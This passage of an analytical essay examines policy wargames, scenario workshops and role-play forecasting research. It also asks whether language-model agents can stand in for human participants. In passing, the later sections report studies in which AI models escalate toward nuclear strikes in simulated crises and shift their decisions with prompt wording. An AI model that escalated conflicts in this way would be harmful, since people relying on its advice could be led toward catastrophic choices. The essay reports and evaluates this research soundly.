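Players in three of the four exercises wanted their governments to be able to judge AI systems without relying on the developer. Players in Viral Uplift also wanted better information, but more about threats than about models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a game with different rules, in which governments kept falling behind because companies knew more.

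The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. RAND designed all four scenarios in the table, the European one with partners, and each begins with officials who lack an important fact, so participants will naturally ask for better information. If they had been given perfect information but no legal powers, they might have asked for new laws instead.

The lists also leave out costs. Smith and colleagues set out to record which capabilities and plans players wished they had, and players didn't have to give up one to get another. With a fixed budget, players might have dropped the backup infrastructure, which would be very expensive, and kept the private channel to China, which would cost little. The organisers could have tested this by giving each player 100 points to divide among the items.

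Most of the wishes also have no deadline, so they are not yet decision points. In some runs, RAND asked players to work backward from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it. Players in two of those runs discussed shutdown switches for robots and vehicles, and how misuse of the switches could threaten security and civil rights. Some thought the switch would have to be a physical part of the machine, which again means the decision has to be made at the design stage.

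The clearest decision point comes from Europe. In the FlowGPT scenario, the state had funded the developer and praised it in public, so moving against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion. Officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They concluded that funding and procurement could give governments leverage to demand more information. Before a ministry signs a grant or contract with an AI developer, it therefore has to decide whether to make independent testing a condition. The ministry has the power to choose, the options plausibly lead to different amounts of harm, and its bargaining position weakens once it has paid. A pending grant or contract is a clear signpost that the decision is due.

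The agreed crisis thresholds that officials requested would serve as signposts. Without them, players spent much of the session arguing about what they were facing. A threshold might be a certain number of hospitals or power companies reporting attacks on the same day. Ministers could debate the number before a crisis, when the debate would not delay the response.

### Propose it, misuse it, fix it

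In RAND's exercises, players respond to AI systems that other people have built or are building. *Violet Teaming in Practice* describes a workshop in which participants started earlier, by choosing what to build. The name "violet teaming" combines "red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, with "blue teaming", in which they defend it.

The organisers put participants into groups of four or five, and tried to include in each one a technical expert, someone who understood the problem the technology was for, a security specialist and someone who had run government programmes. Every group then followed one imaginary AI capability through three sessions of about an hour:

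1. As advisers to the US Department of Defense, they proposed an AI capability that would improve the detection of disease outbreaks.
2. As a well-resourced group that wanted to cause harm, they considered whether the same capability would be any use to them.
3. As government programme managers, they planned how to introduce it with safeguards against the misuse they had just imagined.

In the second session, groups found that the particular AI tools they considered would have made an attacker's work slower and more complicated, contrary to the usual worry that AI in biology will help people make weapons. They thought it more realistic that somebody would tamper with the detection system so that people stopped trusting its results. If the groups had discussed "AI and biology" in general, they would probably have repeated the usual worry and designed safeguards against it.

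Some of the best safeguards in the third session were not technical. One group dealt with the risk of falsified results by having staff telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. In another case, policy experts applied the test of whether a named actor has the power to choose. They pointed out that a proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group changed its plan.

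The organisers also think that participants were franker about misuse because they knew they would have a chance to fix the problems. This is plausible, since an engineer who likes a project may hesitate to list its dangers if the list could get it cancelled. But the same sequence makes it awkward for a group to conclude that nobody should build the capability, because by the third session the group has proposed it, spent two hours on it and been told to make it work. The organisers recommend the method for technologies that people will want whatever the risks. For other technologies, the facilitator could add "do not proceed" to the options in the third session.

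So far there has been one pilot, and the organisers moderated the groups and wrote up the results themselves.

### Does a repeated pattern prove anything?

If the same outcome recurs in all 43 games, it most likely comes from the game's rules, so the number of games is weaker evidence than it seems.

The rules of Intelligence Rising make races dangerous even if every player behaves perfectly. Each team that deploys a top-level system rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to prevent a good ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one team, 64% with two and 51% with three. The rule may be realistic, but it is the designers' assumption rather than a finding from play.

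Assumptions about the pace of progress matter just as much. A government with two actions a turn gets eight if a top-level system arrives at the end of the fourth turn and sixteen if it arrives at the end of the eighth, so the same players would seem much less slow to act in the second case. The designers made progress faster than they expected it to be in order to challenge players' assumptions, and later found that this faster pace was more accurate than their own forecasts. That counts in the game's favour, although the designers could not have known this at the time.

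The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, used wargames as one of several sources for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario giving its best guess about superhuman AI. The scenario assumes that such AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Players who start from that assumption have much less time to negotiate or regulate than players who start from a slowdown, so exercises are worth running from both starting points. Because the wargames helped shape the scenario, they are not independent evidence for it.

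Facilitators can create patterns too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators differed in how they resolved attempts to nationalise a company and decided whether an advanced system was safe. These rulings often determine the ending. Avin and colleagues had tried to limit the problem in the early games by holding a debrief after each one, where players could dispute the facilitator's decisions. A debrief may correct the facilitator's views for later games, but it can't change the game that has just finished.

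Statisticians have a rough way to allow for this. If *m* games share a facilitator, and a fraction *r* of the variation between games comes from who ran them, then

effective number of games = actual number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With 43 games and three facilitators, *m* is about 14. Nobody has measured *r*. If it is 0.1, the 43 games are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and if it is 0.3, to about 9. Both estimates are too high, because all three facilitators helped design the game and learned from one another.

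The same reasoning applies to the finding that no team delayed deployment. If none of 40 independent teams had delayed, the true share that would delay could still be as high as 7% (at the usual 95% confidence level). If the evidence is equivalent to only 9 independent teams, the share could be as high as 28%. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that teams never delay, though it seems to support saying that they seldom do in this game.

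A real company might choose differently. The teams made their choice at the end of the game, when the facilitator was about to announce who had won and a team that waited might have no later turn in which to benefit. A real chief executive would have to live in the world afterwards. On the other hand, the teams didn't wait even though the players were more worried about AI safety than most people are, which should have made them more willing to do so. All five of the conference games, for instance, took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is widespread.

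The players' backgrounds influenced other results. Those with technical training concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets. In Robot Insurgency, 33 of the 50 people playing the President's advisers were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, which may have made them especially likely to conclude that the country needs more analysis.

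Organisers need to change one thing at a time to find out which patterns are real. They could swap facilitators between matched groups of players, or have someone outside the design team use a written record to decide the results of players' actions. Intelligence Rising could drop the secret question about cheating in half of its games to see whether players still break their agreements. The designers would like other teams to build and run comparable games.

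Smith and colleagues plan a test of this sort for Robot Insurgency, in which some future players may get the rapid attribution that earlier players asked for. If they quickly agree on a response, the lack of rapid attribution was probably what kept earlier players from agreeing sooner. If they still argue about China, the government might do better to spend its money on something other than rapid attribution.

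## Does taking part beat thinking alone?

Swapping facilitators or changing one rule at a time would show which patterns in a game are real, but not whether a careful analyst working alone could have found them. The closest tests of that question come from research on forecasting and scenario planning.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People who recommend exercises often claim that they predict events better than armchair assessment, reveal more risks, reveal different risks, and teach participants more. Any of these four claims could be true without the others.

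| Claim | A fair comparison | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | Both methods forecast the same event, and nobody taking part knows the outcome | Share of forecasts that match what happened |
| More risks | Both methods get the same briefing and the same number of working hours | Number of distinct, credible risks, according to judges who don't know which method produced them |
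| Different risks | The exercise competes with the merged lists of several analysts | Serious risks that only the exercise found |
| More learning | One group takes part while a similar group spends the same time reading | Knowledge and quality of decisions some months later |

Suppose an analyst lists 20 risks of delivery robots and workshop participants list only eight. The workshop was probably still worth holding if two of those eight are serious and missing from the analyst's list. A minister could also learn a lot from a workshop where specialists learn nothing new.

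Prediction is the easiest of these to score because forecasts can be compared with what happened. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, ran a series of experiments on it.

### Acting out other people's disputes

Green (2002) opens *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* with the case of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. In 1999, the government split its remaining generating business into three, and Contact wanted to know how its competitors would behave. Its executives role-played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because they clashed so badly with what they believed, but a Contact manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

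A single story told after the event is weak evidence, so Green tested participants on real conflicts they were unlikely to recognise. In one, from 1975, Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries were sending troops to the border, and Saudi Arabia had called them to talks. Participants had to predict whether Syria would release more water, Iraq would bomb the dam or Iraq would declare war.

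The test worked like this:

1. Everyone read the same short description, usually with changed names. In a conflict about Dutch artists, for example, the Netherlands became "Histavia".
2. Everyone received the same list of three to six possible decisions.
3. Some students picked the decision they thought most likely. So did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The experts worked by email and could take as long as they liked.
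4. Other students each took one role, met in groups and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green treated the group's decision as its forecast.
5. Green discarded answers from people who correctly identified the conflict, and counted a forecast as right if it matched what had really happened.

The role-players were therefore trying to get more water, or a pay rise, from the people they were negotiating with, not to predict anything.

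Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combined the results for eight conflicts:

| Conflict | Random guess | Students judging | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players threaten to strike | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
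| A manufacturer asks a supermarket chain to sell its appliances | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telephone company makes a hostile bid for a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| A steelmaker considers building new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes the grading of her job | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses threaten further strikes over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
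| **Average** | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

An earlier working paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), reported 32% accuracy for students who used their own judgement, based on a slightly different set of forecasts.

Few people expected this result. When Green and a colleague surveyed 77 academics, students and practitioners with an interest in conflicts, the typical respondent expected game theorists to be right 50% of the time and student role-players 40%.

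The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If each method were equally likely to win each conflict, that would happen about once in 256 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the conflicts are not a random sample of the world's disputes, because Green and his colleague chose them.

Deciding which forecasts were right also took some judgement. Green asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each possible answer would have been as a forecast. In three of the eight conflicts, most of them thought that no answer on the list fully matched what had happened. Role-play forecasts still scored higher, averaging 6.6 against 4.3 for game theorists' forecasts and 4.1 for answers picked at random.

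### What makes the difference?

Each role-play took about five people to produce one forecast, so the advantage might come from using more people. Green's data count against this explanation. Between 7 and 18 game theorists forecast each of the eight conflicts, and their most common answer was right in three, while the most common role-play result was right in seven.

Another possibility is that role-players do better because they have thought about the other side's point of view, which an analyst could do alone. Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested this in their 2011 paper *Role Thinking*. They asked people to imagine how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, and then to predict the decision. Second-year university students were right 33% of the time, and experts, who were postgraduates at a naval school, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the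 time. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, their decisions were right 60% of the time.

Talking the problem over with a colleague may not be enough to improve forecasts. Green (2003) found in his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, that collaboration did not appear to affect accuracy. In a related study that let some experts discuss the conflicts before forecasting, those who worked alone were right 44% of the time and those who collaborated 42%. This evidence is weaker, because the study includes only 22 collaborative forecasts and nobody recorded what the collaborators did together.

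The gain most likely comes from interaction between people whose roles conflict. An analyst thinking through a pay dispute alone can assume the nurses will accept a reasonable offer. In a role-play, the person playing the nurses' negotiator can reject it, and the managers then have to come up with something else.

A case that Green later excluded fits this explanation. A drug company's board was in conflict with the users of one of its drugs, but the role-play included only board members. With nobody to oppose them, the role-players were right 76% of the time and the game theorists 84%. Some decisions about autonomous systems are also made within a single organisation. If a carmaker's engineers are choosing whether to fit a manual shutdown and no outsider is involved, these experiments give no reason to prefer a role-play to an expert.

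### A better way to think alone

Unaided judgement is a weak comparison, because people who work alone can also use a method. Green and Armstrong (2004) tested one such method on the same eight conflicts in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. Experts listed as many similar past cases as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched each outcome to one of the possible decisions. Green and Armstrong then applied a fixed rule, taking the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

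These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used no method. Green's thesis reports 45% for experts who used analogies without collaborating. Accuracy reached 60% when an expert could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. That is about as accurate as role-play, but the figure comes from 23 forecasts, and the people who could think of several relevant cases may have been better forecasters anyway.

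The rule did slightly better than the experts, whose final predictions were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows how useful knowledge can go unused. Kahneman was on a team designing a school course, and its members predicted that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. He then asked an experienced member to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of such teams had given up and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The experienced member had known about the other teams when he made his first prediction, but nobody had asked him to use that knowledge.

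An analyst could use the method for autonomous systems that have good comparisons. To predict how taxi drivers will respond to robotaxis, for example, the analyst could look at how they responded to ride-hailing apps in ten cities. The method is much less helpful for AI agents that spread through computer networks on their own, because there are few past cases to list.

### Who ran the experiments?

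Green and Armstrong produced nearly all of this evidence and favoured the method. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, had already reported that role-play was right 56% of the time and unaided opinion 16%. The 2002 study reused role-play results from Armstrong's earlier work for four of its six conflicts.

Peer review was a weaker check than usual on Green's paper. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, says he expected reviewers to reject the paper because it challenged existing beliefs. With the editor's permission, he told Green the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. This makes independent testing more important, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

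Armstrong admits that the researchers began with a hypothesis, which could have affected how participants behaved. But he thinks the design favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the students did the exercise in class and may not have taken it seriously.

Critics also questioned whether this was a fair test of game theory. Five economics students gave the game theorists' explanations of their forecasts an average of only 2.2 out of 10 for applying the theory. This low score weakens any verdict on game theory, but matters less for comparing role-play with experts thinking alone. Other commentators suggested that game theorists might do better with different kinds of conflict. Green added three new conflicts for the 2005 study, chosen to suit game theorists. Their accuracy improved to 39% on these, but role-players reached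 63%.

A commentator called Bolton raised a more awkward objection, which appears in the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). Bolton argued that designing a role-play takes some knowledge of game theory, because the designer must first work out who the parties are and what they can do. If so, the analyst who wrote the briefing deserves some of the credit for a successful role-play. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that his critics' concerns did not threaten his conclusion.

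In 2005, Green found no research other than his own and Armstrong's that compared the accuracy of such methods. Armstrong had asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the study. A success by a sceptical team would be stronger evidence than another by supporters.

### From pay disputes to autonomous systems

Green's conflicts had few parties and a short list of possible outcomes, which the researchers usually wrote after the conflict ended. The roles were also familiar. A student who has never been a nurse still has a fair idea of how it feels to want more money from an employer, but nobody knows what it is like to be an AI agent that no one controls.

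For finding decision points, the most important feature of Green's experiments is that everyone received a list of outcomes in advance, so nobody had to think of one themselves. The experiments therefore cannot test Schelling's argument that people in games run into things that would never have occurred to them.

The results apply best to disputes such as one between a taxi drivers' union and a robotaxi company that wants to enter the union's city, because Armstrong thought role-play worked best when two conflicting parties respond to a large change. They apply less well to Intelligence Rising, in which four teams have conflicting aims but the facilitator decides much of what results from their actions. They hardly apply to Robot Insurgency, in which all the players advise the same president and the attackers are scripted.

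An exercise with senior officials would also cost more than a role-play with students. Green estimated that a student's time costs at most a sixth as much as an expert's, so a one-hour role-play with six students costs no more than one hour of an expert's time. A two-hour exercise with 12 senior officials uses 24 expert hours, which would be enough for several analysts to use structured analogies instead.

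Researchers could run Green's test on a case involving autonomous systems. They could disguise California's dispute with Waymo over closed freeway lanes and give it to people who had not followed the news. Some would play the roles of the company, the regulator and the highway patrol, while others would work alone. All would choose between no action, a fine, a ban from freeways and a ban from every road. To test whether role-play also reveals more risks, they could withhold the list of options and ask each group to write its own.

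### Do scenarios cure overconfidence?

Advocates of scenario planning often claim that considering several futures teaches people to be less overconfident. Experts can certainly be overconfident. Innovations Report's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* summarises another study by Green and Armstrong, in which experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41% of the time.

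Before a workshop, a planner might be sure that robotaxis will carry 10% to 15% of a city's passengers in 2040, and afterward widen that range to 3% to 30%. The change is an improvement only if the planner's ranges had been too narrow.

Experiments disagree about whether scenarios have this effect. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, could find only three earlier experiments on scenarios and managers' judgement, all with students:

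- In Schoemaker's 1993 experiment, business students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. There was no control group.
- In Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 experiment, psychology students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group about forecasts such as Chicago's murder rate decades ahead.
- In Meissner and Wulf's 2013 experiment, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a choice was worded, and the students rated their own decisions as better.

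Phadnis and colleagues worked with people who make such decisions for a living. At three American transport planning agencies, they invited executives, officials and other experts to judge real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, which the expert read about beforehand and discussed with a group in the morning. After lunch, everyone compared results across all the scenarios. The experts answered the same questions before the workshop, after the morning discussion and at the end of the day.

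Experts changed their recommendation or confidence level in 55% of cases in the first workshop and 70% in the second. But they did not become more or less confident overall. On the scale used in the second workshop, average confidence was 0.811 before and 0.814 after.

Discussing a scenario in the morning made experts more favourable to an investment that would be useful in that scenario and less favourable to one that would not. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible investments.

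The agencies wanted to use the experts' advice, so there was no control group, and some people might have changed their answers just because someone asked them twice. The random assignment makes the effect of the scenario more convincing, since similar experts moved in different directions after discussing different futures. This difference also suggests a problem for workshops that give each group only one society. A group that spends the day in a society with a weak regulator may come to favour a ban on delivery robots because the organisers assigned it that society. Groups should therefore visit the other societies before they vote.

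The study can't show whether taking part was necessary, because the experts both read about the scenario and discussed it before they answered again. An analyst who read the same brochure alone might have changed their opinion just as much. A change of opinion also doesn't show that the new opinion is correct, and with 30-year investments it takes a long time to find out.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, wrote that Phadnis and colleagues had not replicated Schoemaker's finding. Schoemaker objected that the two studies were too different for one to refute the other. Derbyshire and colleagues want more experiments, but they acknowledge that online experiments, though easier to run, lose much of the social side of a workshop, and that studies in real organisations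 are hard to repeat elsewhere because organisations differ so much.

### When separate analysts can match a group

A workshop of 12 people should be compared with 12 analysts working alone rather than with one, because people who never meet can do surprisingly well if someone combines their answers.

Suppose five analysts predict whether a robotaxi company will fight a recall in court. Each has a 70% chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, because it is wrong only if at least three of them are. Now suppose they meet first, and one of them, the director, gives a prediction that the other four adopt. All five will seem to agree, but the group will be right only 70% of the time, because it no longer uses what the other four know.

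Combining answers does not help if most people are wrong. If each analyst had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 32% of the time. Combining also tends to reduce error less than role-play did in Green's research. Armstrong puts the usual reduction at about 12%, whereas Green's role-players made 47% fewer errors than game theorists.

A vote can also fail to combine facts that people hold separately. For example, three officials might be choosing between two delivery-robot companies, North and South. All three know that North is cheaper and can start sooner. Each also knows one fact in South's favour that the others don't. The first knows that South reports every near miss, the second that its robots have a manual shutdown, and the third that its staff answer emergency calls within a minute. If every fact counts equally, each official sees two points for North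 and one for South, so North wins a secret vote by three to nil, even though all the facts together favour South by three to two.

A discussion could reveal this, but only if the officials mention what the others don't know. If they spend the hour agreeing that North is cheap and quick, they will choose North with even more confidence. It is safer for each official to write down every relevant fact they know before anyone speaks, and then for someone to read out the combined list.

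An anonymous Delphi survey could also bring out such facts, but only if the experts give reasons as well as answers. Green and Armstrong cite a 2001 review by Rowe and Wright as evidence that Delphi is valuable, and suggest using it to help experts judge how similar past cases are, though they did not test this.

### Which claims do the experiments support?

The experiments support the claim that taking part predicts events better than thinking alone, but only for role-play of disputes between a few parties with conflicting aims. They do not support using discussion workshops to predict events, and people working alone with a good method gain part of the same improvement.

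Green's experiments can't show whether exercises reveal more risks, because everyone started from the same list of possible outcomes. They weakly suggest that exercises reveal different ones. None of the seven game theorists picked the real outcome of the telephone takeover, while four of the ten role-plays reached it. The theorists had read that outcome on the list and dismissed it, so role-play may help people take seriously a danger they already know about. Scenario workshops change people's judgements, but these studies don't show that the new judgements are better.

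It would make sense for a team studying delivery robots to first collect written lists of risks from separate analysts. The team could then role-play the disputes on those lists, for example to explore what a robot company would do if the council tried to cut its fleet.

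## Can AI agents replace the participants?

Organizers need a dozen analysts to collect a dozen risk lists, and six people with a free afternoon to run a six-party role-play. A language model can do either job in minutes. The organizers tell the model to answer as a regulator, a taxi driver or a robot company's lawyer, have it work through the exercise, and repeat this as often as the budget allows.

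If one analyst writes the prompts and reads the answers, no people interact, so the exercise is a faster form of armchair assessment. It could still be a good one. Using a model also weakens Schelling's argument for games, because a model trained on the writing of millions of people can suggest things that would never have occurred to the analyst.

### Agents against people working alone

The most detailed comparison so far comes from Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. They chose four AI products, from one already in wide use to one that hardly exists:

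- a chatbot companion for lonely people
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative
- an app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying

In each run, six agents based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, filled in a futures wheel, the exercise that traces rings of consequences outward from one event. Each agent had a one-word attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", and never saw the others' answers. The agents sorted their own consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers did 30 runs for each product, and runs after about the 20th added few new risks.

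For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in futures wheels, and 18 people in each group could ask an AI for suggestions. Another 290 experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from.

| Source | Distinct risks per product |
|---|---|
| Agents (average run) | 27 to 47 |
| Experts without AI help | 7 to 17 |
| Laypeople without AI help | 14 to 20 |
| Experts with AI help | 23 to 32 |
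| Laypeople with AI help | 13 to 23 |

The risks the agents identified were also broader in scale. Raters judged 93% of them to be systemic, meaning they could spread through a whole society or market. For risks identified by experts without AI help, the share ranged from 12% for the griefbot to 100% for the assisted dying app. For experts with AI help, the highest share was 63%, and the paper gives the lowest as 24% in one place and 43% in another.

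Raters considered the risks people listed more likely and more severe than the agents' risks, but less novel. The researchers also found a difference in emotional tone when they read the lists. Laypeople wrote "People could die", for example, while agents wrote like administrators about "regulatory fragmentation" and "compliance costs".

However, every human participant worked alone, and a futures wheel is normally a group exercise. The study therefore compares agents with individuals and can't show whether agents could replace a workshop.

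The agents' scores also benefited from their instructions, which included a definition of a systemic consequence based on European AI rules. The raters judged the risks against a definition from the same source. An agent could score well by adding "globally" to an ordinary worry. One specialist who reviewed the griefbot list doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

The count also overstates the number of distinct risks. Of the 21 systemic risks listed for the chatbot companion, 12 mention mental health or mental healthcare, and "Mental health emergencies rise globally" and "Widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems" are separate entries. The agents did not cover every subject, either. Social risks made up 78% of their list for the toy, and environmental risks were almost absent for all four products.

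There are no real outcomes to check these risks against, so a high rating means only that a risk sounded plausible to an expert. Rating risks this way favours familiar worries, which may be why the risks people proposed scored well on likelihood and badly on novelty.

The most useful part of the study may be its interviews with seven leading specialists, who reviewed the agents' risks for the three less mature products. They found the lists broad, and one admitted they had never thought about some of the risks in that way. But they added 19 more. One specialist asked what happens if a child tells the toy that somebody is hurting them, and whether the school or the police would ever hear about it.

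That question is close to a decision point, because the manufacturer must decide before selling the toy whether it will pass on such a disclosure, and to whom. The agents described 103 systemic risks without naming anyone who could still prevent the harm. The researchers hadn't asked them to, though, and a different prompt might have led the agents to do so.

### Five experts, one model

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, go further and hand a model the whole process of building societies and choosing between them. Their example is Germany's energy system up to 2050. A single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plays every participant:

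1. Five simulated experts cover policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They agree on the scope of the exercise.
2. They choose 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the speed of permits.
3. They define three states for each factor, such as low, medium and high.
4. They score how far each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of every other, from −3 to +3, and how confident they are in the score.
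5. They set the starting conditions for 2025 and rule out impossible combinations.
6. Software uses cross-impact balance, the method of finding combinations that support themselves, to simulate 10,000 paths to 2050. It varies the scores at random, and varies the less confident ones more.
7. Ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, unions and consumers, weigh up four of the paths and select one.
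8. Three more simulated experts turn the chosen path into numbers for energy models.

The fourth step shows why replacing human participants with AI agents is appealing. With 15 factors and three states each, the panel needs 1,890 scores. At one minute per score, human experts would need more than 31 hours, and few would stay to finish. Ross and Ross say their method can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost. They also keep the full transcript of more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the stated reason for a score, which is a better record than most human workshops leave.

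They did not compare the results with those of a human panel, so nobody knows whether real experts would have chosen similar factors or scores. The choice of path is even less informative about real stakeholders, because the panel had instructions to prefer paths that reach net-zero emissions by 2050.

The larger problem is that the panel's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. If five engineers from different companies independently conclude that a brake design is unsafe, each has had a separate chance to notice a mistake. Five experts simulated by one model share the same training, so an error in the model, such as the assumption that distrustful voters always demand a strong regulator, is likely to affect all five. Ross and Ross instruct the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but the same model writes both sides of the argument and determines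 the outcome.

The formula used to discount the 43 games of Intelligence Rising gives a rough idea of the loss. Nobody has measured how much this panel's errors overlap, but if *r* were 0.8, five voices would be worth 1.2 independent experts, and a thousand only 1.25.

Running the simulation 10,000 times doesn't solve this, because the software hardly varies scores that the model assigns with very high confidence. If one of those scores is wrong, nearly all the runs share the mistake.

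Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert. This would probably help, but the models have learned from much of the same text. The only way to find out how much it helps is to measure how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Do models play like people?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an early test, compared 48 teams of national security experts with three now-obsolete OpenAI models in the same US–China crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4o matched them on only nine. When a model wrote out a team's discussion, the simulated players kept up what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the result.

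More recent models still differ from human players. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same choices that graduate students had faced in four simulations run by American universities. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about what picking at random would give, since each choice had three to six options.

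That drop may come from the set-up. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, but the published prompt has the model produce both rounds at once, for every country. A model that plays every side also lacks a live opponent, the likely source of the advantage in Green's role-plays. It is also unclear how good 54% is, because nobody measured how often two teams of students would have agreed.

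The models in that study mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where models led rival nuclear powers, they behaved quite differently. Payne scored escalation on a scale where 725 is an expanded nuclear campaign and 950 is a final nuclear warning. GPT-5.2 typically peaked at 175 in open-ended games and at 900 in those with a deadline. When models did back down, they became less aggressive but never made concessions.

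An organiser who used GPT-5.2 to play a government could therefore get a cautious one or a reckless one depending on whether the scenario had a deadline. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews findings that rewording a prompt, or just running it again, also changes what models decide. In one study, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two AI-played nuclear powers and argue that the cause of such escalation is still unknown.

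People are also inconsistent, and deadlines affect them. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that this counts against simulation, since even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. But a simulated player can be useful without being a perfect copy. To test whether a plan survives a hostile opponent, an organiser can use any opponent that finds the plan's weaknesses. Predicting what the Chinese government would do requires evidence that the model behaves like that government, which none of these studies provides.

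### Forecasting as well as the professionals

AI systems have become very good at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares its professional forecasters with bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals scored only 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

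Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten bots, losing to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so adding more bots is no substitute for picking good ones. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, though those people made their forecasts in 2024.

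These results weaken the case for holding a workshop just to predict events. They don't settle whether AI can find decision points, because contestants in a forecasting contest don't write the questions. A bot might predict very accurately whether Waymo will issue another recall by March, but people planning for driverless cars in 2019 needed someone to ask what the cars would do at a closed freeway lane.

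A decision point also needs two forecasts, one of the harm that follows if the council limits the number of delivery robots and one of the harm that follows if it doesn't. Only one of these futures will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other directly. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) makes a related distinction between estimating what is likely and exploring several futures to decide which one people want. People would still have to make that choice even if the forecasts were perfect.

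### What a simulation can't supply

A model playing a wheelchair user can object to delivery robots on the pavement, but it cannot consent to them on behalf of the people who will have to get past them. Its objection may also be stereotyped. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites research with 3,200 participants across 16 identities, which found that models standing in for people can misportray groups and flatten the differences within them.

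Models also lack local knowledge that nobody has written down. A school crossing guard may know that parents park across one kerb every afternoon, which would force the robots into the road. An organiser can add this to the prompt, but only if they know to ask the guard.

Replacing the participants also loses benefits that would come after the session. A simulated council's vote to limit the fleet doesn't commit the real council to anything. The real transport official and police chief don't meet, although they may need to trust each other when the robots block an ambulance. In Turn Zero's blog post *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), a wargame designer accepts that AI can draft the scenario, play the opponent and write the first report, but still wants a person to get the right people into the room, notice how they react and make sure that somebody uses the findings.

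How much these losses matter depends on the purpose of the exercise. An analyst who only wants a first list of risks loses some local knowledge, which later interviews could partly restore. A city that wants its departments to agree on who can stop the robots loses nearly all the benefit of the exercise.

### Combining people and AI

Most of the researchers and designers who have tried these tools recommend combining AI agents with people. Fröhling and colleagues propose having agents produce a broad list of risks, which experts then judge and add context to. They didn't test the full sequence, but experts who could ask for AI suggestions listed more risks than those who couldn't.

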